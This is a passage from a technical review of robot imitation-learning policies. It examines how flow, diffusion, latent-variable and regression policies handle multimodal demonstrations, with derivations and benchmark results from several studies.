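This lies between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever $z$ is between −0.55 and 0.55, which happens 42 per cent of the time. The same calculation can be continued for more steps:

| Equal steps | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Inside the crate | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 42% | 35% | 1 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 3.3% | 11 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.008% | about 4,500 |

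Four integration steps, the default for GR00T N1.6, would leave one robot in 30 driving into the crate even with perfect velocities. The ten steps used by π0.5 would almost eliminate these collisions. But these figures depend on the distance between the modes relative to the spread of the noise. With modes at −0.1 and +0.1, ten steps would still leave about 37 per cent of the outputs in the middle half of the gap. For an action chunk, the relevant distance is between whole chunks, so small differences that persist over many timesteps add up.

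Sampling in two steps has a second problem. After the first step, the sampler is halfway between the noise and the mean, but the network was trained on points halfway between the noise and a real example. In the corridor, those training points are centred on −0.5 and +0.5, while the sampler's points are centred on 0. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* tested this on 11,200 pairs of half-finished images. A separate network, trained to estimate from image structure how far generation had progressed, placed the genuine halfway points at 0.49 and the sampler's points at 0.25.

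*One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* (Frans, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the network for large steps. The network receives the step size as an input and learns to make one large step end where two steps of half the size would. This adds about 16 per cent to the compute needed for training. The method removes the bias towards the mean, but a single pass through the network then has to do all the stretching, so the limit that Salmona and colleagues proved applies in full.

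In practice, large robot models lose surprisingly little performance when they sample in one step. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) compared single-step sampling with the usual four to ten steps in six vision-language-action models. The simulation tests also included a smaller policy trained from scratch. Of the 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 met the paper's criterion for equal performance, and the usual number of steps was clearly better in only four. On real robots, the overall success rates differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. Since one step of an ideal flow gives the same output as squared-error regression, the most likely explanation is that most states in these tasks had only one mode, or that averaging the modes did no harm. The single-step trajectories were also less diverse, as expected from the derivation.

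### Zones of starting noise

The split of the corridor's noise values at 0.253 is an example of a general result. *MOSS* proves that if the map from noise to actions is continuous and reproduces the target distribution exactly, each mode has its own zone of starting noise. These zones don't overlap, and the probability of drawing noise from a zone equals its mode's share of the target distribution.

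The zones also have some thickness. Suppose the map stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most $e^{\Lambda}$, and a noise value leads to an action at distance $\gamma$ from the border between two modes. Then all noise within $e^{-\Lambda}\gamma$ of that value leads to the same mode.

This doesn't contradict the calculation of the bridge, because *MOSS* divides the whole action space, including the gap. Every action to the left of the crate's centre counts as "left", even one that hits the crate. A policy can therefore have clean zones and still hit the crate.

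In a trained policy, errors blur the borders between the zones. *MOSS* shows that the mode stays the same as long as the action differs from the ideal one by less than $\gamma$. Close to a border, $\gamma$ is small and a slight error can change the mode, so the strip where the mode is uncertain widens as errors grow. The paper lists four sources of error: too few demonstrations, an uneven split between modes, the limited steepness of the network and too few sampling steps. The guarantee covers only the mode, so an action that should have been −1 but came out as −0.3 still counts as "left" even though it hits the crate.

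The researchers looked for zones in the starting noise of an ordinary flow policy that could reach its goal by four routes, one above another. In 939 successful runs, the average vertical component of the noise rose steadily with the height of the route, from −0.30 for the lowest to 0.29 for the highest. They then drew new noise centred on each route's average. The policy took the intended route in 62 per cent of runs for the lowest route and 56 per cent for the highest. It did so in only 29 per cent of runs for the second-lowest route, and took the lowest route instead in 52 per cent.

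The experiment confirms that the noise influences the route, but it is weaker evidence of blurring. The new noise again had a standard deviation of 1, so each batch would have covered several zones even if the borders between them were perfectly sharp. The noise drawn for later chunks could also have changed the route.

### How a latent code loses the mode

A latent-variable policy can lose the choice of mode during training because the training loss penalises codes that differ from the prior. The loss multiplies this penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each demonstration's distribution of codes and the prior, by a regularisation weight $\beta$ and adds the result to the reconstruction error.

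Proposition 1 of Datres and colleagues states how much information the code needs. Let $M$ be the demonstrated mode, $A$ the action, $Z$ the code and $S$ the observation. The mutual information $I(A;Z\mid S)$ measures how much the code reveals about the action beyond what the observation already does. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the decoder turns a demonstration's code into an action outside the demonstrated mode. For an observation $s$ with $K$ modes, and $\rho$ no worse than guessing among equally likely modes,

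$$I(A;Z\mid S=s)\ \ge\ H(M\mid S=s)-H_b(\rho)-\rho\ln(K-1).$$

$H(M\mid S=s)$ is the entropy of the mode, or the uncertainty that remains about it after the observation, and $H_b(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ is the allowance for errors. The proposition averages this over all observations. The decoder can get information about the demonstrated mode only from the code, so a low error rate requires an informative code. With two equally likely modes, reconstructing the mode perfectly requires 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals one bit. An error rate of 10 per cent still requires 0.37 nats.

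Corollary 2 shows what the penalty allows. The average penalty is never smaller than the information in the code. But the network always has the option of a code that ignores the action, which has no penalty and gives some total loss $C$. The best solution can't have a higher loss than that, so

$$I(A;Z\mid S)\le \frac{C}{\beta}.$$

In the evenly split corridor, with an absolute-error loss averaged over the chunk, ignoring the code gives $C=1$. With $\beta=10$, the code can contain at most 0.1 nats, too little to identify the side with an error rate of 10 per cent. A code that identified the side perfectly would reduce the reconstruction error by 1 but add a penalty of at least 6.9. Even with the smallest possible penalty for the information in the code, the total loss would be lowest at an error rate of 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

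ACT's default weight is 10, which Datres and colleagues judge likely to produce policies with a single mode. This isn't a theorem, because $C$ depends on the task and the scale of the actions. A weight above the limit rules out an accurate code, but a weight below it doesn't guarantee one. In their experiments, some codes collapsed at weights well below the limit.

A different penalty avoids this conflict by comparing only the overall distribution of codes with the prior. Suppose that all codes below zero mean left, all codes above zero mean right, and together they form the bell curve of the prior. This penalty is then zero, although the code identifies the side perfectly. The usual penalty would be 0.69, because each half differs from the whole bell curve. However, even when the overall distributions are similar, the robot may still draw codes for which the decoder hasn't learned to produce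 valid actions. The decoder is also a continuous map, so Proposition 2 applies to it, and codes near zero may lead into the crate.

A smaller weight alone could make ACT worse. ACT always decodes the mean of the prior, which in this example is zero, exactly on the border between left and right. If the code has collapsed, the decoder doesn't use it, and ACT produces the majority action when there is a clear majority, as absolute-error regression does. To benefit from an informative code, ACT would also have to sample its codes at run time.

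## Controlled experiments with a known number of options

Ordinary robot recordings don't list the valid options, so it is hard to tell whether a failed action lay between two of them. Several research groups have therefore built tasks in which they know every valid route and can count the paths that follow none of them.

### Four navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues built four tasks in which a point has to cross a square without touching an obstacle. Circle offers two routes. Sequential offers four, through two left-or-right choices in a row. In Radial, 16 goals surround the starting point, with an obstacle between each pair of neighbouring directions. In Corridor, 15 obstacles leave 16 gaps, all leading to the same goal. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations, split evenly between the routes. A policy receives one small image of the starting position and outputs the whole 60-step path, which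 it cannot then correct.

A run succeeds if the path touches no obstacle, ends close to a valid endpoint and is at least 80 per cent as long as the average demonstration. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Policy | Circle (2 routes) | Sequential (4) | Radial (16) | Corridor (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent-variable, usual penalty | 96 | 94 | 48 | 47 |
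| Latent-variable, penalty on the overall distribution of codes (two versions) | 88–92 | 93–94 | 34–47 | 40–43 |
| Latent-variable, a flow generates the code | 100 | 96 | 46 | 48 |
| Latent-variable, discrete codes | 57 | 67 | 52 | 52 |
| Flow | 94 | 91 | 49 | 44 |
| Diffusion | 100 | 89 | 44 | 41 |

The regression policy produced an averaged path on every task and never succeeded. It appears to be trained to minimise absolute error, as the latent-variable policies are, so the even split between routes was the worst case for it.

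All the generative policies covered at least 94 per cent of the routes in Radial and Corridor, but only 34 to 52 per cent of their paths there were valid. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 37, but its table includes a 34.) Coverage can be high despite many invalid paths because a route counts as covered if just one of the 200 runs in an evaluation follows it successfully. Gao and colleagues recommend measuring success separately for each strategy, which would show whether a policy follows a route reliably or only occasionally.

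The policy with discrete codes did best on the two hardest tasks but was unstable on the easy ones. On Sequential, it averaged 67 per cent for both success and coverage, as it would if two training runs were nearly perfect and one failed completely. Datres and colleagues show one such failure on this task. They dropped the policy from later comparisons after it also did badly in preliminary tests on Push-T.

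### Why half the paths failed

According to the theory, the failures on the 16-route tasks may occur because the map from noise to paths stretches distances too little, so that many noise values land in the bridge region. To test this, the researchers drew 4,096 noise values for each task and picked 100 pairs that led to different routes. They moved from one noise value in each pair to the other in 100 small steps to find where the route changed. They measured the stretching there by dividing the distance between the paths on either side of the change by the distance between their noise values.

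The measurements for the flow policy are below. The distances are fractions of the square's width, calculated by dividing one published figure by another.

| Task | Distance between neighbouring routes | Stretching, relative to that distance | Invalid samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.56 | 7.9 | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.14 | 17.7 | 0.1% |
| Radial | 0.08 | 2.6 | 53% |
| Corridor | 0.02 | 1.7 | 59% |

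The diffusion policy showed the same pattern. As the theory predicts, the steep maps worked and the gentle ones often failed. An invalid sample is a failed path, so the last column isn't independent evidence for this. The success rates of the same runs were 100, 99, 47 and 41 per cent, which is 100 minus the last column, within rounding. The paper's text gives slightly different bridge fractions for the two hard tasks, 46 per cent for Radial and 55 for Corridor, perhaps because it counts only the points between the paired noise values.

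The inequality behind Proposition 2 gives an estimate of how many failures the gentle slope explains. If the measured stretching is the true value of $L/D$ and the 16 routes are equally likely, no route in Radial can have a probability above 4.2 per cent, so at least 32 per cent of the samples must be invalid. For Corridor, the figure is 47 per cent. That would account for most of the failures. However, the same calculation requires 5 per cent of the samples on Circle to be invalid, and the measured share was zero. The route there changed within a single small step, so the measurement could not show how steep the map was. The measured stretching for Radial and Corridor is also only a lower limit, so the slope may explain fewer failures than estimated.

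Another possible cause is imprecision. In Corridor, neighbouring routes are only about 2 per cent of the square's width apart, so a slightly inaccurate path hits an obstacle even if the policy has clearly chosen a route. Taking the latent-variable policies' codes from demonstrations instead of drawing them at random provides a partial check. For the version with the usual penalty, this raised the share of valid paths on the two hard tasks by only three percentage points. Few of its failures therefore came from random codes landing in the wrong place, unless the codes of neighbouring routes overlapped even for real demonstrations.

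The results with discrete codes support the same conclusion. That policy picks its codes from a list, so no continuous path leads from one route to another, yet it still failed on nearly half of its runs. However, it has a different weakness, because it draws two codes independently and some combinations may never have occurred in training.

The choice of code mattered more with a penalty on the overall distribution of codes. The share of valid paths was 14 or 21 percentage points higher with codes from demonstrations than with random codes, depending on the version. The difference grew to almost 60 points without additional measures to keep the codes well spread. The decoder could reconstruct many of the demonstrated routes, but random draws often missed the codes it had learned.

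The weight of the usual penalty also had to be much smaller than the theoretical limit. On Sequential, no weight above 0.365 can keep the error in identifying the route below 10 per cent, but success fell from 94 per cent at a weight of 0.01 to 73 per cent at 0.02 and zero at 0.04. On Circle, where the limit is 1.25, success had fallen to 17 per cent at a weight of 0.31. Too small a weight also reduced success. At 0.001, the codes on Circle identified the side perfectly but success was only 77 per cent, presumably because the codes drawn at run time no longer resembled those from training.

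### Blending between close neighbours

Across the four tasks, from Circle to Corridor, the flow policy's success falls as neighbouring routes get closer together. This fits an older result about diffusion models. In a one-dimensional experiment by Aithal and colleagues, a model produced fewer in-between samples when two modes were farther apart. But the number of routes also rises from Circle to Corridor, so these tasks can't show whether the distance between routes or their number matters more.

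Aithal and colleagues found the same kind of blending in images. They trained a model on pictures with one column for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but some of the generated pictures did. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra fingers.

Samples between modes were rare in the simple experiments. It took 100 million draws from the one-dimensional model to show their distribution clearly, whereas the flow policy failed on more than half of its paths in Corridor. Later work on robots is consistent with the older finding that smooth networks handle closely spaced modes poorly, but the frequencies are so different that the older experiments can't be used to estimate how often a robot will fail.

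### One valid route can be enough

Datres and colleagues also tested a choice between two options on a real surgical robot. Its instrument had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen, on one side or the other of a spot that represented a tumour or other delicate tissue. There were 45 demonstrations for each side. The policies received only the position of the instrument's tip and the state of the gripper. They predicted ten steps at a time and executed two before predicting again.

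Each policy had 20 runs. The splits between the sides are calculated from the published entropies:

| Policy | Successful runs | Grasped the sensitive spot | Split between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | none |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | 50:50 |
| Latent-variable, usual penalty | 17 | 2 | about 70:30 |
| Latent-variable, overall penalty, first version | 13 | 3 | about 58:42 |
| Latent-variable, overall penalty, second version | 17 | 2 | 100:0 |
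| Latent-variable, a flow generates the code | 16 | 0 | about 78:22 |

The regression policy closed the gripper on the sensitive spot in all 20 runs, the most dangerous failure possible in this task. It failed even with new observations every two steps, because a small drift to one side never led it to choose that side.

The policy with the second version of the overall penalty always chose the same side. It succeeded in 17 of 20 runs (85 per cent), as often as the latent-variable policy with the usual penalty, which used both sides. The two sides were equally good, so ignoring one did no harm. The flow policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference is not statistically significant.

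In the navigation experiments, the regression policy failed because it found no valid route at all. Datres and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a policy must cover the modes to succeed, but one that always took the same gap in Corridor could succeed every time while covering only one of the 16 routes. Covering the others becomes useful when something may block the usual route, such as a new obstacle or a joint that has reached its limit.

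The policy that ignored one side grasped the sensitive spot twice, possibly because of poor aim. The policy with a flow-generated code never touched the spot but completed fewer grasps than the flow policy, so success counts alone aren't enough to rank the policies by safety. Twenty runs are also too few, because a policy with no dangerous grasps in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 14 per cent.

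### Flow policies with one step and with several

*VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares three policies on a simulated obstacle course with several routes to the goal. It reports success rates of 89 per cent for Diffusion Policy, 2 per cent for a flow policy called FlowPolicy and 91 per cent for the paper's own design, also called VFP. On a real version of the course, with ten demonstrations for training, Diffusion Policy succeeded in six of ten runs, FlowPolicy in none and VFP in eight. FlowPolicy often drove straight at the obstacles.

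In another real task, a two-armed robot had to put one cup inside another, and either cup could go on top. FlowPolicy raised both hands to a similar height and moved them towards the middle, where the cups collided or fell. It failed in all ten runs. Diffusion Policy succeeded only twice and VFP three times, so averaging was not the only difficulty.

FlowPolicy samples in a single step, so its failure is weak evidence about policies that take four or ten. Zhai and colleagues blame flow matching itself, because the network learns only the average of conflicting velocities, but this averaging does no harm if the sampler takes enough steps. The flow policy on Circle took ten and succeeded in 94 per cent of runs.

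VFP also generates its actions in one step, but it chooses a mode first. It draws a hidden code that selects one of several small flow networks, each specialising in some of the routes. The selected network has fewer modes to separate, so a single step can be enough.

A flow policy with several steps can divide its runs almost evenly among the available options. Jia and colleagues trained one on 200 demonstrations of a navigation task with four passages. In 100 runs, it used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times, about what equal odds would give. The remaining three runs apparently did not get through any of them.

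The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalises the absolute error of the finished action. The counts for the four passages changed to 10, 36, 40 and 4, which is far too uneven to be chance. Absolute error favours the median, which here lies near the two central passages. A designer who adds such a term to make generation accurate in fewer steps might lose most of the runs through the outer passages.

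A deterministic policy on the same task started from the robot's recent actions instead of noise. In some runs it reached the goal, always by the same route, and in others it got stuck near an obstacle. MARS, the policy that Jia and colleagues propose, mixes recent actions with noise. A small network uses the current observation to set the amount of noise for each coordinate. Across four real tasks, MARS had a 16.67 per cent higher average success rate than the ordinary flow policy and took about 5 milliseconds per prediction instead of 28.

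In one simulated task, the modes were changes in speed rather than routes, and a vehicle could cross an intersection safely by either slowing down or speeding up. In the real tests, the ordinary flow policy drifted towards a single mode when it had few demonstrations or too much training, which Jia and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A policy that uses both modes early in training may therefore use only one later.

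### Two heads that choose separately

The parts of a policy can each choose a valid option and still contradict each other. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a policy with two flow heads in *Making two action heads agree*. One head predicts the joint angles of an arm and the other predicts the position of its hand, so both describe the same movement. The simulated arm had to pass a wall in the middle of its workspace. For each of 500 starting positions, a script recorded one demonstration passing on each side.

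When each head drew its own noise, the two chose different sides in 48.3 per cent of the cases in which both predicted paths were valid. If the heads go left with probabilities $q$ and $p$, independent choices would give a mismatch rate of

$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p,$$

which came to 48.4 per cent here. The heads therefore didn't coordinate at all, just like independently predicted tokens.

Giving both heads the same starting noise didn't reliably make them agree, because a value that produces left in one head can produce right in the other. Over eight training runs, sharing the noise made agreement slightly more likely in four and slightly less likely in the other four. Giving both heads an additional shared random number had no measurable effect. The velocities that the heads learn to predict don't depend on this number, so the ideal network's output doesn't depend on it either.

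A penalty for disagreement between the two heads cut the mismatch rate to 24 per cent, but it also cut the share of samples in which both heads produced a valid path from 77 to 53 per cent. One possible reason is that the heads can reduce their disagreement by moving towards the middle, where the wall is.

A shared token worked much better. During training, both heads received a token marking which of two groups a demonstrated movement belonged to. An algorithm had found these groups without labels. At run time, the computer drew one token and gave it to both heads. The heads then disagreed in only 0.02 per cent of cases, and both paths were valid 99 per cent of the time. With four possible tokens for the two sides, however, the heads disagreed in 7.3 per cent of cases, and both paths were valid only 64 per cent of the time. The method depends on a sensible grouping of the demonstrations.

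A hidden code learned during training gave no mismatches at all, but for an undesirable reason. In all five training runs, both heads chose the same side almost every time. To distinguish this from real coordination, Sun and colleagues subtract the observed mismatch rate from the rate expected by chance. The result can be at most

$$2\sqrt{q(1-q)\,p(1-p)}.$$

This limit is 0.5 if both heads split their choices evenly, but only 0.02 if both go left 99 per cent of the time. A policy that has lost one of its modes therefore can't get a high score, even if its heads always agree.

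### Few direct tests of autoregressive policies

None of these experiments counts how often an autoregressive policy picks each mode or lands between them, and a limited search found no others that do so on a task with known modes. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) compares four ways of turning actions into tokens, including binning and FAST, within the same autoregressive policy. It measures task success, which doesn't show whether a failed run averaged two options or simply missed its target.

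The closest substitute is Chan and Kao's experiment with four blocks around a bowl, but the researchers supplied the first tokens, so it doesn't show how often the policy would have chosen each option on its own. The discrete-code policy on the navigation tasks isn't autoregressive either, since it draws its codes independently and then decodes the whole path at once.

*VQActFlow* (2026) states that policies with discrete actions or skill codes represent the modes explicitly but commit to one in a single prediction. This is plausible in theory, and the four navigation tasks would be a good test of it. The test would need to report the decoding method, because greedy decoding would show only one of the learned routes.

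Evidence on the Behavior Transformer and energy-based policies is similarly thin. Jia and colleagues include both in their navigation task but show only pictures of the resulting paths. Gao and colleagues cite a success rate of 83.3 per cent for energy-based policies on an insertion task, compared with 6.7 per cent for squared-error regression. The task allows an error of only 1 millimetre, so the difference may reflect precision as much as the handling of several modes.

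### Differences from ordinary robot tasks

Each navigation task has a fixed layout, so the policy receives almost the same image with all 1,000 demonstrated paths, which makes the ambiguity as clear as possible. Camera images from a real robot vary much more, so a regression policy that averages the demonstrations in Circle may behave differently on a real robot, even if the operators disagreed just as much.

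The modes are also unusually distinct and balanced. The researchers separated them with obstacles and recorded about the same number of demonstrations for each, whereas human operators often have a favourite route and vary continuously around it. An uneven split can change the result. In a test without a robot, Sun and colleagues found that a policy with a learned hidden code kept both modes when the data were balanced but lost one when the split was 92:8.

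Predicting a whole path at once can raise or lower the failure rates. A robot that takes a new observation every few steps might correct some of the bad paths in Radial and Corridor, but it would also have new chances to switch between options, which a policy that makes only one prediction can't do. Of the tests by Datres and colleagues with built-in modes, only the tissue grasping included new observations along the way.

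Finally, the models were small. Training one on a navigation task took 20 to 40 minutes on a single graphics card, and the tissue-grasping policies received four numbers instead of camera images. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters could produce a steeper map and make fewer aiming errors, but it might memorise more of its training data.

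## Benchmark comparisons: how much ambiguity the data contain

Regression never succeeded in the tasks with built-in modes, but on most standard benchmarks it does about as well as a flow policy. Either these benchmarks contain little ambiguity, or regression can handle the kind they contain.

Older comparisons, by contrast, favoured generative policies. In 2021 Implicit Behavioral Cloning far outperformed squared-error regression on the 1-millimetre insertion task. The Behavior Transformer, which chooses a cluster of actions and refines it with a second network, followed in 2022, and Diffusion Policy in 2023. Pan and colleagues list Diffusion Policy among the papers that attributed such gains to handling several modes. By 2023 this was the standard explanation for the success of generative policies.

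These comparisons are flawed because the network often changed along with the training objective. The generative policies used large transformers or U-Nets and predicted long action chunks, while the regression policies they were compared with usually had simpler designs.

### The same network for regression and flow

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both. The benchmarks included assembly with robot arms, a simulated kitchen, a dexterous hand with 24 joints, and LIBERO. For the regression policy, they set the network's noise and time inputs to zero and trained it with a squared-error loss to output the action directly. The flow policy took nine steps to produce its output. For most single-task benchmarks, they repeated the comparison with three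 network designs, each with about 20 million parameters and trained three times.

Regression fell more than 5 per cent short of flow on only a handful of tasks. These are some of the results in per cent, using the best of the three networks for each method:

| Task and input | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, positions | 98 | 95 |
| Push-T, images | 92 | 90 |
| Kitchen, positions | 100 | 98 |
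| Transport, positions | 88 | 68 |
| Transport, images | 84 | 94 |
| Tool-Hang, positions | 86 | 68 |
| Tool-Hang, images | 78 | 44 |

The methods nearly tie on Push-T and Kitchen, the tasks researchers had used to demonstrate the value of modeling several modes. The large gaps are on Tool-Hang, which requires very exact positioning, and Transport, a long task that requires coordination. Pan and colleagues describe both as high-precision tasks. But regression did better than flow on Transport with image inputs, so precision doesn't explain every difference either.

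The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of method. On Tool-Hang with position inputs, regression scored between 40 and 68 per cent depending on the network, and flow between 68 and 86, so regression with its best network matched flow with its worst. Researchers in older studies who gave each method a different network could easily have mistaken the effect of the network for that of the method.

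### Looking for modes in a trained policy

Policies can score similarly but work differently, so Pan and colleagues also looked for modes directly. They chose states where several actions seemed reasonable, such as the start of a Kitchen run, when the arm can begin with any of several tasks, or the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang, when operators had paused for different lengths of time. They sampled many actions from the flow policy in each state and plotted them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a page while keeping similar points close together. The actions formed a single cloud. The researchers also estimated each action's quality by continuing the run from it several times, and found that the good actions were spread evenly through the cloud.

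They then had the robot execute the mean of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. If the samples had come from separate modes, their mean would often have landed between those modes. The score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

Both tests measure the trained policy rather than the recordings, so a flow policy that had lost one of its two modes during training would pass them even if the operators had used both. The Kitchen operators did complete their jobs in different orders.

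In a third test, Pan and colleagues ran a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that each observation led to exactly one action. They recorded its successful runs as a new set of demonstrations, so policies trained on this set had no conflicting actions to average. Flow still did better than regression, by 72 per cent to 64, compared with 78 to 58 on the original human demonstrations.

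Pan and colleagues conclude that ambiguity can't account for the whole gap. That is correct, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so ambiguity could still account for more than half of it. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. To imitate human inconsistency, they added occasional delays, and then delays and noise, to the policy that generated the demonstrations. If inconsistency were what makes regression perform worse, the gap should have widened. Averaged over three smaller networks, the gap was 15 points on the deterministic recordings, 8 with delays, 11 with delays and noise, and 29 on human demonstrations. Human recordings evidently differ from machine-made ones in some way that affects regression, but artificial delays and noise don't reproduce it.

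### A two-step policy without sampling

If flow's advantage doesn't come from representing modes, something else in the method must help. Pan and colleagues isolated it with a *minimal iterative policy*, or MIP, which predicts the action and then corrects its own prediction once. Let $o$ be the observation, $a$ the demonstrated action and $z$ random noise. The network $\pi$ also receives a number that marks the pass, 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Training minimises

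$$\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\|^2 .$$

The first term is ordinary regression. The second teaches the network to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy of it. On the robot there is no noise, and the computer calculates

$$\hat a_0=\pi(o,0,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi(o,\;0.9\,\hat a_0,\;0.9).$$

MIP always gives the same action for the same observation, so it can't reproduce a split between left and right. It still reached 92 per cent on Tool-Hang with position inputs, compared with 86 for flow and 68 for regression.

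MIP needs both its second pass and its training noise. With one of the networks, plain regression averaged 46 per cent success on Tool-Hang. Adding noise to a single pass raised this to 54 per cent, while using two passes without noise lowered it to 33 per cent. MIP, which combines two passes with noise, reached 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from its first pass alone.

MIP wouldn't necessarily average at a fork in the way regression does. In the corridor with a 60:40 split, an ideal first pass outputs the mean, −0.2, and the second pass receives −0.18. The ideal response to an input $x$ is

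$$\tanh\left(90x-\tfrac12\ln 1.5\right),$$

which at −0.18 is practically −1. The second pass would move the robot from the crate to the left-hand route, and would fail to do so only if the split were within about 0.3 percentage points of even. A real network has almost no chance to learn this, because an input of −0.18 would require training noise more than seven standard deviations from zero. MIP's scores show that a policy can do well on these benchmarks without copying the variety in the demonstrations. They say little about what it would do in front of the crate.

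Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large model by fine-tuning Physical Intelligence's π0 on LIBERO in four ways. The success rates in per cent were:

| Group of tasks | Regression, squared error | Regression, absolute error | Flow | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 92.6 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| Goal | 94.6 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Spatial | 97.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

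Squared-error regression stayed within five points of flow in every LIBERO group, although π0 had learned to generate actions with flow before the fine-tuning, which may have favoured flow. Absolute error did much worse than squared error on LIBERO-10, the group with the longest tasks. On Tool-Hang, absolute error raised regression's average success over the three networks from 51 to 64 per cent, but flow reached 83 per cent.

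### Why conflicting recordings may never meet

A policy can average actions only if the data contain different actions for the same observation, or for observations that the network can't tell apart. Pan and colleagues argue that benchmark data seldom contain such conflicts, because the observations have many dimensions and the demonstrations are few. Even a coarse grid with two points per dimension has $2^d$ points in $d$ dimensions, which is more than a million for $d=20$.

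If 100 operators drive past the crate, each from a slightly different position and in slightly different light, no two camera images will match. The network can learn "left" for one image and "right" for a similar one if its output can change quickly between them. The resulting policy is deterministic, but it takes both routes across runs because the starting positions vary.

Regression policies behave this way in Kitchen. In 1,000 runs per method, Pan and colleagues found that regression completed the jobs in about as many different orders as flow. Datres and colleagues measured the variety of orders with their own policies and got an entropy of 3.4 bits for regression and 3.1 for flow, where a higher value means more variety.

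It might seem that flow, with its repeated steps, could switch more sharply from one observation to the next. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this for the case of a single mode. If the velocity changes by at most a factor $L$ with the observation, the finished action changes by at most

$$L\sqrt{1+\kappa^{-1}},$$

where $1/\kappa$ is the variance when the actions follow a bell curve. For a variance of 1, the same as that of the starting noise, the extra factor is only 1.41, however many steps the sampler takes. They also measured the sensitivity of trained policies by nudging the robot and comparing the outputs before and after. Regression was the more sensitive of the two in every test, with 0.90 against 0.45 on Push-T and 1.71 against 1.41 on Tool-Hang.

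Even a sharp switch is continuous, so some images between those that lead left and those that lead right must lead into the crate. The bridge region now lies among the observations instead of the noise values. A robot that starts there will hit the crate every time, whereas a flow policy would draw new noise and might get past. A benchmark that averages over random starting positions would record this as a slightly lower success rate.

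Sparse data can explain why the two methods nearly tie, but not why flow keeps its lead on Tool-Hang. Pan and colleagues attribute that lead to corrections in the later steps, which keep actions closer to demonstrated ones when the robot has left the recorded paths.

### Counting modes in the recordings

Datres and colleagues estimated the ambiguity from the recordings alone. For a given recorded state, their program finds similar states in other demonstrations of the same task, at most one from each. It collects the 10 or 30 actions that followed each state and compresses each sequence to two numbers. Then it fits a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together and calculates the distribution of actions at exactly the given state. This last step is needed because slightly different states call for slightly different actions, and simply counting clusters could make those differences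 look like disagreement between operators.

To count the modes, the program draws 4,096 samples from this distribution and moves each one uphill to the nearest peak. A peak counts as a mode if it is reached by at least 2.5 per cent of the samples. The published estimates for robot datasets are averages over 1,000 states each. For the four navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the program used only starting states and found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 modes.

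The estimates for the robot datasets are below, with the results of the regression and flow policies that Datres and colleagues trained on them. The results for Push-T, Kitchen and BlockPush are from the best checkpoint.

| Dataset | Modes, 10 actions | Modes, 30 actions | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, positions | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| Kitchen, positions | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.78 of 4 | 2.83 of 4 |
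| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.99 of 2 | 1.61 of 2 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 | 94% | 92% |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 | 58% | 34% |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The simulated datasets all come out close to one mode. Datres and colleagues also tried a narrower and a wider definition of "similar", and no simulated dataset exceeded 1.24 under any definition. The surgical task, whose designers built in two modes, is clearly different.

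Among the simulated datasets, the ambiguity estimate doesn't predict which policy does better. Flow and regression nearly tie on Kitchen, which has the highest count, while flow has a clear lead on Push-T, which has one of the lowest. Pan and colleagues, using their own networks, found a gap of only three points on Push-T. Training details therefore probably explain more of these differences than ambiguity does, including flow's poor result on Meta-World, where a latent-variable policy reached 74 per cent. Regression produced an average of 34 action chunks per second, against 6 for flow.

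The average number of modes can be close to one even if a few important states have several. If 7 per cent of the states in a dataset had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.07, the same as for Push-T. Yet a policy that averages the demonstrated actions can fail a run because of just one state with two modes. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a run or at branching points. In their surgical task, regression failed every time, although the estimated average was below 1.5 for the ten-action chunks used there.

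Low counts can also result from sparse recordings, because the program can't detect disagreement without similar states from at least two demonstrations. With the narrowest definition of "similar", the estimate for Kitchen was exactly 1.00 even though the operators had worked in different orders, probably because few states had enough neighbours. A network trained on the same recordings has equally few conflicting examples to fit, so a low count may still correctly predict that regression will do well on them. It is less reliable for predicting what would happen with ten times as many demonstrations in the same kitchen.

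### Regression heads in vision-language-action models

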